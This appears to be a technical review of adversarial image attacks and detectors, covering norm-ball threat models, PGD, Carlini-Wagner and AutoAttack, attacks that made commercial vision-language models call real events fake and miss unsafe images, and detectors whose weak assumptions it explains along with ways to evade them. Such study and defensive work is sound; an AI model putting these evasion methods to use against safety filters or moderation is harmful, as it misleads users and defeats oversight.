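# Detecting and filtering adversarial images, and testing those defences against attacks outside norm bounds

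## Adversarial examples, norm balls and how defences are scored

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model err, although a person would still label it correctly. In an early and much-copied case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a dog. People still saw a dog, but the image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) labelled it "ostrich". Researchers discovered the problem in 2013 and it remains unsolved, although Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey in 2018.

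One defence is to retrain the classifier to resist adversarial images. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector or an input transformation. A detector gives each image a suspicion score and rejects those beyond a threshold. An input transformation alters every image, for instance by compressing or blurring it, before the classifier receives it. How well any of these defences works depends heavily on which alterations the tester allows, what the attacker knows, and how the tester scores the results.

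### Norm balls

Ideally, a test would allow every altered image that people would still label the same way. Akhtar and colleagues write their general definition of an attack around such a set. Nobody can compute it, because it lives in human judgement, so researchers use a stand-in that a program can check. They take all images whose pixel difference from the original, measured by a chosen norm, is at most a budget ε. This is a norm ball. If an image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the two common balls are

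$$B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\}$$

$$B_2(x,\varepsilon)=\Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

The L∞ ball limits how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once. The L2 ball limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or all of them very slightly.

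*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It includes CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, where each image has 32×32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. For these images, the leaderboard uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, and an L2 budget of 0.5. Neither ball contains the other. An attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 produces an L2 change of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is the largest possible within the L∞ ball and well over the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows only about 2.3/255 per number if spread evenly, but an attacker can instead use it to move one number through half its range, far more than the L∞ budget allows.

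Brightening the whole picture by 20/255 is a change that people barely notice, and nobody would relabel the image because of it. But the brightened image is well outside both norm balls. Its L∞ distance from the original is two and a half times the L∞ budget, and its L2 distance is about 4.35, nearly nine times the L2 budget. Most warping, recolouring and restyling also falls well outside both balls.

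The ball can also be too large. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attack images fooled people too. Such images are not adversarial examples, and errors on them should not count against a classifier.

The researchers who made norm balls standard knew most of their limitations. Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, but they still used three. Norm balls let researchers make claims that others could refute. "No image within 8/255 of this one changes the label" is precise, and an optimiser can search for a counterexample. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-ball setting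 "highly limited" but defends it as a useful exercise. It argues that the exact definition helps researchers work in a principled way towards strong defences, and that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That second argument seems right, but, as the paper also says, success inside the ball does not carry over to attacks outside it.

### What the attacker knows

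The norm ball defines which changes an attacker may make to the image. A full threat model also includes the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label) and what the attacker knows.

A white-box attacker has the model's design and weights, and so can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the model and study its answers, or build the attack image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that papers use these terms for different assumptions, and recommends that any threat model assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

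For add-on defences, it matters more whether the attacker knows that the defence is there. An attacker may have all of the classifier's weights without knowing that a detector runs alongside it. The evaluation that takes the least effort, a fixed-image test, assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The tester makes attack images against the undefended classifier, then tests the defence on them unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the images with knowledge of the whole defence, including any detector or transformation.

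Carlini and colleagues consider tests that don't adapt the attack to the defence "of very limited utility". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The rule is strict, but many detectors have passed tests on fixed images and then failed when somebody attacked them deliberately.

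### Three standard attacks

**PGD.** Projected gradient descent is the workhorse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the ball and repeat one update:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss (its error on the correct label $y$), $\theta$ its weights and $\alpha$ a small step size. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back into the ball, which for L∞ means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

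**Carlini-Wagner.** This attack looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $f$ drops to zero or below exactly when the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. A search over the constant $c$ balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on 100% of images. The form of the objective is as useful as the result, because an attacker who faces a detector can add a third term for the detector's score.

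**AutoAttack.** Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that plain PGD often fails because its step size is fixed and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks to zero when the model is very confident. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its labels, but can leave PGD without a usable gradient. AutoAttack therefore runs four attacks in sequence. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size and use different losses, one searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. If any of the four succeeds on an image, the defence is counted as failing on that image.

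Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For one CIFAR-10 model, they measured 26.93% robustness, compared with the reported 66.9%.

AutoAttack is a good minimum test for a plain classifier but suits add-on defences badly. The RobustBench leaderboard, which relies on it, excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, which rules out many input transformations. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly, and concludes that the benchmark is unrealistically strong. A less favourable reading is that these detectors have passed only a test on fixed images, since AutoAttack does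 not penalise an image for looking suspicious.

### The same attacks on current models

Adversarial images can now harm people who use vision-language models, which take an image with a text question and reply in prose, to check facts, moderate content and choose products. Sceptics used to ask, fairly, who was harmed when a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon.

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attacked such systems with ordinary PGD in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they used several versions of CLIP, an open model that maps images and captions into a shared vector space, and altered each image until its vector resembled that of a chosen target. With ε = 8/255, they moved the vectors of eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing, towards that of the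 phrase "fake news". Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview then called the events fake in 100% of trials, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero at a perturbation size of 4/255 when Zhang and colleagues tried to pass one celebrity off as another. Attacks on medicine boxes with prominent lettering needed 32/255, and an attentive viewer can sometimes see the pattern.

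In September, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a stronger method in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. It matched the target in several late layers of CLIP, where earlier attacks had used only the last one. At 16/255, the images succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. On six of those models, the average was 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the victim model's descriptions of the altered image and the target were similar, which is a looser standard than misclassification. In the moderation tests, which needed no such judge, the share of unsafe images flagged fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

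All of these attacks stay inside an L∞ ball, the setting that defenders have studied longest.

### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training is the main defence that changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, usually PGD, which finds the worst allowed change to each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. Their first CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and by 2021 the best entry on RobustBench had reached 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, counts 98 such models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 L∞ list. The method has withstood adaptive attacks better than most defences. Its weakness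 is that it trains only against changes in the allowed set $S$, so it gives no assurance about changes outside $S$.

Detectors and input transformations leave $\theta$ unchanged. A transformation $T$ replaces the prediction $f(x)$ with $f(T(x))$, so the system still labels every input. $T$ might be JPEG compression, random resizing or purification, in which a generative model moves the image back towards natural images. A detector lets the system reject an input instead of labelling it, which complicates scoring because a system that rejected everything would never mislabel an attack image.

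### Scores

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image should count only if no allowed change would make the system misclassify it. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard (in effect, infeasible at scale) even for very small networks, so testers run an attack and count the images still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound. If PGD fails on 60% of images, true robust accuracy is at most 60%. A weak attack therefore makes any defence look better. Certified methods prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

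Detectors need different metrics. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly rejects, and the detection rate is the share of attack images that it catches. Changing the threshold to catch more attacks also makes the detector reject more clean inputs, so a detection rate means little unless it is reported with the false-positive rate.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack image as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A high AUROC can mislead when few false positives are acceptable. Suppose that 5% of clean images look odd and score higher than every attack image, while the other 95% score lower than every attack image. The AUROC is 0.95, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives must set the threshold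 above every attack image, so the detector catches no attacks.

Operators ultimately care about failures of the whole system, in which the classifier mislabels an attack image and the detector lets it through. Testers cannot calculate the rate of these failures by multiplying the classifier's error rate by the detector's miss rate. Suppose 70 of 100 attack images fool the classifier and the detector misses 10 of the 100. Multiplying the rates predicts 7 failures, but there are 10 if all the missed images are among the 70, and an adaptive attacker tries to produce that overlap. Rejecting the 30 images that the classifier labelled correctly can also raise the detector's score, though it prevents no system failures.

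The last mistake is to ignore the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. A detector with 90% detection at 5% false positives might guard a service where one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. The table gives this share for other mixes, with detection held at 90%.

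| Attacks among inputs | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

The top row describes a test set with equal numbers of clean and attack images, and the bottom row describes a service that receives one attack per 1,000 inputs. In the bottom row, more than half of the alarms are false even when the false-positive rate is only 0.1%.

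## Detectors that read a model's internal signals

An adversarial example may change each pixel by only a few brightness steps, too little for a person to notice. The difference must grow as the image passes through the network, because by the last layer it is large enough to change the label. Most detectors therefore measure the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. They take a list of numbers, called features, from the network, such as the output probabilities or the activations of a hidden layer (the values it passes to the next layer). They usually compute a suspicion score by comparing these features with those of clean training images.

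Every such score is based on a guess about how attack images differ from natural ones. The detector accepts any attack image that doesn't differ in that way, no matter how much its pixels have changed. The six classic designs date from 2016 to 2018. They are now mostly of historical interest as defences, but newer detectors still reuse their parts.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest feature is the classifier's own confidence. The network computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

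$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's largest softmax probability as a score. A low score suggests that the classifier has made a mistake or that the image is unlike its training data. The method needs no attack images or extra training, though they warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own.

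As an attack detector, it assumes that attacks leave the classifier unsure. That is reasonable for an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, since the image then lies just across the boundary between two classes, but it is a poor assumption for an attack that continues past that point. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that networks often assign a higher probability to an attack image's wrong label than to the original image's correct label. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others, so an attacker can choose to produce high-confidence errors.

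Results for this score are correspondingly inconsistent across datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used it as a baseline on a CLIP model. Its AUROC against the same Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.63 on STL-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### A classifier trained to spot attacks

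A defender can train a second network to produce a score instead of choosing one by hand. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small subnetwork to tell genuine images from attacked ones using the activations of an intermediate layer of an image classifier. The method relies on attacks leaving a pattern in those activations, and on future attacks leaving a similar one. Metzen and colleagues reported that a detector trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker attacks, but this result doesn't show whether it would catch stronger ones.

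Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the detector and tested it. It caught 99% of images from two simple attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large gradient step, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% while wrongly rejecting 28% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. These tests used fixed images that were not designed to evade the detector.

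A trained detector learns a boundary between the clean images and the attack images in its training set. It has not been trained on new kinds of change, and if such a change leaves the activations on the clean side of the boundary, the image passes.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from an idea about geometry. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and many researchers picture that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Feinman and colleagues assumed that attacks push images off this surface. Their detector takes the class $t$ that the classifier predicts and measures how crowded the image's neighbourhood is with training images of that class:

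$$\hat K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and $\phi(x)$ is the last hidden layer's activations for $x$. Each training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are close to those of $x$ and almost nothing if they are far away. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. A low density suggests that the image does not belong to the class the classifier assigned it.

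The score works when an attack image has left its true class but is still far from the wrong one. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that it may fail when the image lies very near the wrong class. They therefore also measured uncertainty by running the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and recording how much the outputs varied. They trained a logistic regression classifier to combine the two scores, using images from FGSM, JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), a forerunner of PGD that repeats small FGSM steps. The classifier's overall AUROC was 0.93 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

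In their own experiments, as BIM ran on a few MNIST digits, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The detector looks up the density for the predicted class, so an attack that runs for longer can make the image look more normal.

Carlini and Wagner found that, in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the attack image had a higher density than the original photograph, so no threshold could make the detector work. Feinman and colleagues had reported a lower density for 92% of Carlini-Wagner images. The two teams used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the version that limits the number of changed pixels, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version. The disagreement suggests that low density was a property of particular attack settings, not of adversarial examples in general.

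### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in feature space alike, although some features vary widely among clean images and others hardly at all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the natural spread. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is

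$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector. It is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, so a very negative value is suspicious. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 3 and the other 0.5. Moving 2 units away from the average along the first feature adds (2/3)², or about 0.44, to the squared distance. The same move along the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16.

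The full detector computes this score at several layers, because early layers often separate attack images better than the last one. It also nudges each input in the direction that improves its score, which helps separate normal from abnormal inputs. A logistic regression then weights the layers' scores. Fitting this regression requires attack images, even though the distance itself comes only from clean data.

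The method assumes that the features of clean images form one cloud per class, all with the same shape, and that those of attack images lie outside every cloud. The score depends only on the distance to the nearest cloud, so an attack image whose features fall well inside the wrong class's cloud scores as clean.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how an image's neighbours are spaced instead of how near they are. The idea comes from how volume grows. Doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by 2², and doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by 2³. If points fill a region evenly, the rate at which a growing ball takes in new points therefore reveals the region's dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this around a single point. With $r_1,\dots,r_k$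 as the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are ln(1/4) = −1.386, ln(2/4) = −0.693 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their average is −0.693, and the estimated dimension is the negative reciprocal, about 1.44. If the distances were 3, 3.5 and 4 instead, the estimate would be about 7.1. More similar distances suggest a higher dimension because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface in a high-dimensional region, so the neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

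The formula for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the estimate. LID can therefore separate points that density cannot. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

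Ma and colleagues argue that attack images should have high LID because an attack can alter every pixel independently. Natural images vary in far fewer ways, so the attack almost certainly moves the image off the surface where they lie, to a place where its neighbours come from several classes. The detector estimates LID at every layer, using random batches of 100 clean images to reduce computation, and combines the estimates with a logistic regression. Ma and colleagues trained a separate version for each of five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.99 for the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 0.82 for FGSM. Lee and colleagues tested LID on a different network and measured an AUROC of only 0.82 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

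Ma and colleagues left attacks with different confidence levels for later work. Within weeks, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested such attacks in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, along with images made on a different network. LID was ineffective on the images from the other network, even though making them required no access to the defended classifier or knowledge of the detector.

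The geometric argument also assumes that the attack uses all the degrees of freedom available to it. Tinting a whole photograph takes only three numbers, one per colour channel, so there is no obvious reason for it to raise the local dimension. If the neighbours' spacing stays typical of natural images, the score will too.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

These detectors are less general than they look, because each one's logistic regression learns how a particular attack shifts the scores. Lee and colleagues tested this by training three detectors only on FGSM images and comparing them with versions trained on the attack used in the test. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a change just large enough to change the predicted class.

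| Detector | Training images | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | Same attack | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Density and confidence | FGSM only | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| LID | Same attack | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| LID | FGSM only | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

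Mahalanobis distance performs best, and it loses little except on DeepFool. The AUROC of 0.162 is far below 0.5, which means that the detector ranks most attack images as *less* suspicious than clean ones. Ma and colleagues found an even lower score, 0.03, when they tested an uncertainty detector trained on FGSM against a long-running version of BIM. They suggest that BIM had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that switching off random units barely changed the output. FGSM images look uncertain and these looked very certain, so a detector trained to flag uncertainty got nearly every comparison wrong.

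The Mahalanobis detector has since shown the same weakness. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it as a baseline for their own method in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. On a ResNet for Tiny-ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.79 when they tuned it to each attack and 0.39 when they did not. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Rebuilt baselines often do worse than the originals, but such a large drop on one network and not the other suggests that the detector is risky to deploy without knowing which attack to expect.

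### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel built deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) without using attack images. They reasoned that an attack image starts in the right class, since its pixels still show the original object, and ends in the wrong one, so some layer in between must have moved it. An image that early layers place among pandas and late layers place among buses is therefore suspect.

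The method stores every training image's activations at every layer. For a new image, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar activations at each layer (75 in the experiments) and collects their labels. It then counts how many of those neighbours disagree with each candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x): i\neq j\}\big|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, repeats included. To decide whether a count is unusually high, DkNN compares it with the counts for a held-out set of clean, correctly labelled images. The fraction of those images with a count at least as high is the candidate label's p-value. DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value and calls that value the prediction's credibility.

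Suppose a network has three layers and DkNN finds 75 neighbours at each. Pandas make up 75 of the neighbours at the first layer, 60 at the second and 5 at the third, and the rest are buses. Across the three layers, 85 neighbours are not pandas and 140 are not buses. If only 2% of held-out images have 85 or more neighbours whose label differs from their own, DkNN answers "panda" with a credibility of 0.02. The label is right, but the low credibility gives the operator a reason to reject the image.

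The p-values make the threshold easy to set. As long as clean inputs resemble the held-out images, rejecting everything with a credibility below 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of them. There is no such guarantee about how many attack images will be rejected. DkNN is about as accurate as the plain network on ordinary images. It scored 99.1% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the plain network, and did slightly better on house numbers and traffic signs.

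Papernot and McDaniel reported that DkNN gave low credibility to images from existing attacks, and that attacks designed against it often had to change what the picture showed. They also discussed feature adversaries, a known threat in which an image is built to copy the internal activations of another picture. DkNN relies on at least some layers still placing the image near its true class. If an attack brings the image's activations close to those of real buses at most layers, including the early ones, its neighbours at those layers will mostly be labelled as buses, and DkNN will classify it as a bus.

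### Prompt responses from a vision-language model

The classic detectors depend on the classifier they protect. Several recent ones use CLIP instead, because it was trained on a huge variety of pictures and can compare an image with any sentence. It compares them by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their vectors point in the same direction.

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far described a detector that uses a CLIP-style model to measure an image's similarity to each of 70 general prompts. The prompts fall into seven groups (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants) and are separate from the class names that the attacked system uses to label images. The CLIP-style model's weights stay fixed during training. The detector condenses the 70 similarities into 43 features.

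Twenty-eight of the features are four statistics for each group: the total positive response, the average, the spread and the maximum. The other 15 are more varied. Two describe whether the response is concentrated in one group or scattered over several. Eight come from a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, one of these features is

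$$E=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2$$

which is large when related prompts respond differently. Two more features are squared Mahalanobis distances, which compare the responses in the two strongest groups with those of clean images. Another two measure how far the responses move when the detector slightly shifts, blurs or changes the contrast of the image, and the last is the length of the image's vector.

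A small neural network turns the 43 features into a score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector on clean and attacked images for each of five attacks: PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and a flow attack. They also tested the PGD-trained detector on the other four attacks. Processing an image and its three altered copies took about 29 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 milliseconds for the confidence score.

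The design assumes that an attack on the class labels will disturb the model's responses to unrelated prompts. This is plausible for a standard attack, which optimises only the scores for class names and does nothing to keep the other responses natural. But the detector compares those responses with the statistics of clean images, so its small network would find nothing unusual in an altered photograph that produces normal responses to "animal" and "vehicle" prompts and remains stable when blurred.

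### Detection from ten captions

Krakover and colleagues designed a detector to work without attack images or access to the classifier. Their method, published in June 2026, measures each image's similarity to ten captions that describe damage, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It first does this for 200 clean images and rescales each caption's similarities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of the ten rescaled similarities that varies most among the clean images. A new image's suspicion score is the same combination of its own rescaled similarities.

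They call the method "zero-shot" because it fits no parameters to attack images. That description is generous, because they chose the captions by hand based on validation results and tested on attack images to choose principal component analysis over simpler ways of combining the scores. The captions' wording matters a great deal, since "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked images.

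The main tests used Tiny-ImageNet, four classifiers and seven attacks, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that need one. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93 for three of the classifiers and 0.85 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the Mahalanobis detector tuned to each attack did better. The table compares some of the results with those of a much older technique, which estimates the noise in an image from its wavelet decomposition (a breakdown of the image into coarse and fine detail).

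| Classifier attacked | Captions: FGSM | Captions: PGD | Captions: Carlini-Wagner | Wavelets: FGSM | Wavelets: PGD | Wavelets: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.505 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.505 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.509 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.941 | 0.873 | 0.504 |

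The caption method's DeiT-Small scores are identical to those from the validation set, so they are not an independent test. Even without them, a plain noise estimate does about as well as the caption method on FGSM, and the caption method's advantage is largest on the Carlini-Wagner attack, where its own scores are weakest.

Krakover and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for why Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are the hardest attacks to detect. CLIP is sensitive to random noise, which the changes made by FGSM and PGD resemble, whereas those made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool follow the edges already in the picture. Of the attacks the team measured, these two made changes that correlated most strongly with the image's edges. The method therefore mainly detects damage to the image, whether visible or faint. It can detect a smooth warp or a change of colour only if the change makes the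 photograph resemble one of the ten captions, which it need not do.

### FeatureLens and hand-chosen image features

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) goes further and uses no large network. It computes 51 numbers directly from the image. Nine describe how the image's energy is distributed between coarse and fine detail, and 39 describe the strength and direction of local changes in brightness. The other three measure the density of edges, the texture, and how far the image lies from a reference set of clean ones. A small standard classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is an attack.

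That classifier needs attack images for training. Yang and colleagues trained versions on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attack images, using 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images for each. They describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, but their results include detectors trained on it. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test attacks matched, but as low as 86.2% when they differed.

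The AUROC hardly fell, however. A version trained on PGD and tested on Carlini-Wagner had an accuracy of 91.6% but an AUROC of 0.998. Its scores still ranked attack images above clean ones almost perfectly, and the errors came from a threshold that no longer fitted. An operator who meets a new attack has no labelled examples to reset the threshold with, so the accuracy is the more realistic figure.

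Yang and colleagues also tested images that attackers had altered to make vision-language models obey harmful requests. Detection accuracy fell as the changes got smaller, from 94.8% at a budget of 64/255 to 92.4% at 32/255 and 86.8% at 16/255. Attacks on commercial models already work at 8/255.

The paper offers two theorems as evidence that attack images must stand out, but they prove very little. The first is that the squared distance between a clean image's features and the attacked version's is at least the sum of the squared changes in two of those features. This is true of any two lists of numbers, and both changes could be zero. The second is that if an attack moves an image's features far enough, a straight boundary can separate the image from its original. But a boundary that separates one pair of images need not separate attack images from clean ones in general, and an attacker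 can try to control how far the features move.

In practice, FeatureLens relies on attacks disturbing fine detail and local brightness changes, and the features that mattered most to its decisions measured spatial frequency and gradient direction. A low-frequency attack, whose changes vary slowly across the image, adds little fine detail and can leave most edges unchanged. If the 51 numbers stay within their usual range, the image passes, even if a person comparing it with the original would see the difference at once.

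## Detectors that compare an input with altered copies or earlier queries

Slightly blurring a photograph of a dog rarely changes a classifier's answer. Many attack images are more fragile, because the attack tunes its changes to one exact arrangement of pixels. A detector can therefore alter the image a little, run the classifier again and measure how far the output moves:

$$s(x)=d\big(g(x),\,g(T(x))\big)$$

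Here $g(x)$ is the classifier's output, $T$ is an alteration that should not affect that output, and $d$ measures the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $T(x)$. A high score suggests that the input is adversarial.

Choosing $T$ means guessing which variation is harmless. The detector works if $T$ preserves what the classifier needs to recognise a clean image but disrupts the attack. If the attack's changes survive $T$, the classifier makes the same mistake twice and the score stays low.

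### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses simple alterations that discard detail. One reduces the colour depth. At 4 bits, the usual 256 brightness levels become 16, spaced 17 steps apart. Every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102, so a change from 100 to 108 disappears. A change from 108 to 116 crosses a rounding boundary and grows to 17 steps, so squeezing scrambles an attack's pattern without removing all of it. The others are a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area.

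The score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the L1 distance between the output probabilities before and after squeezing. If reducing the colour depth moves the probabilities of two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6), the score is |0.9 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.6| = 1.0.

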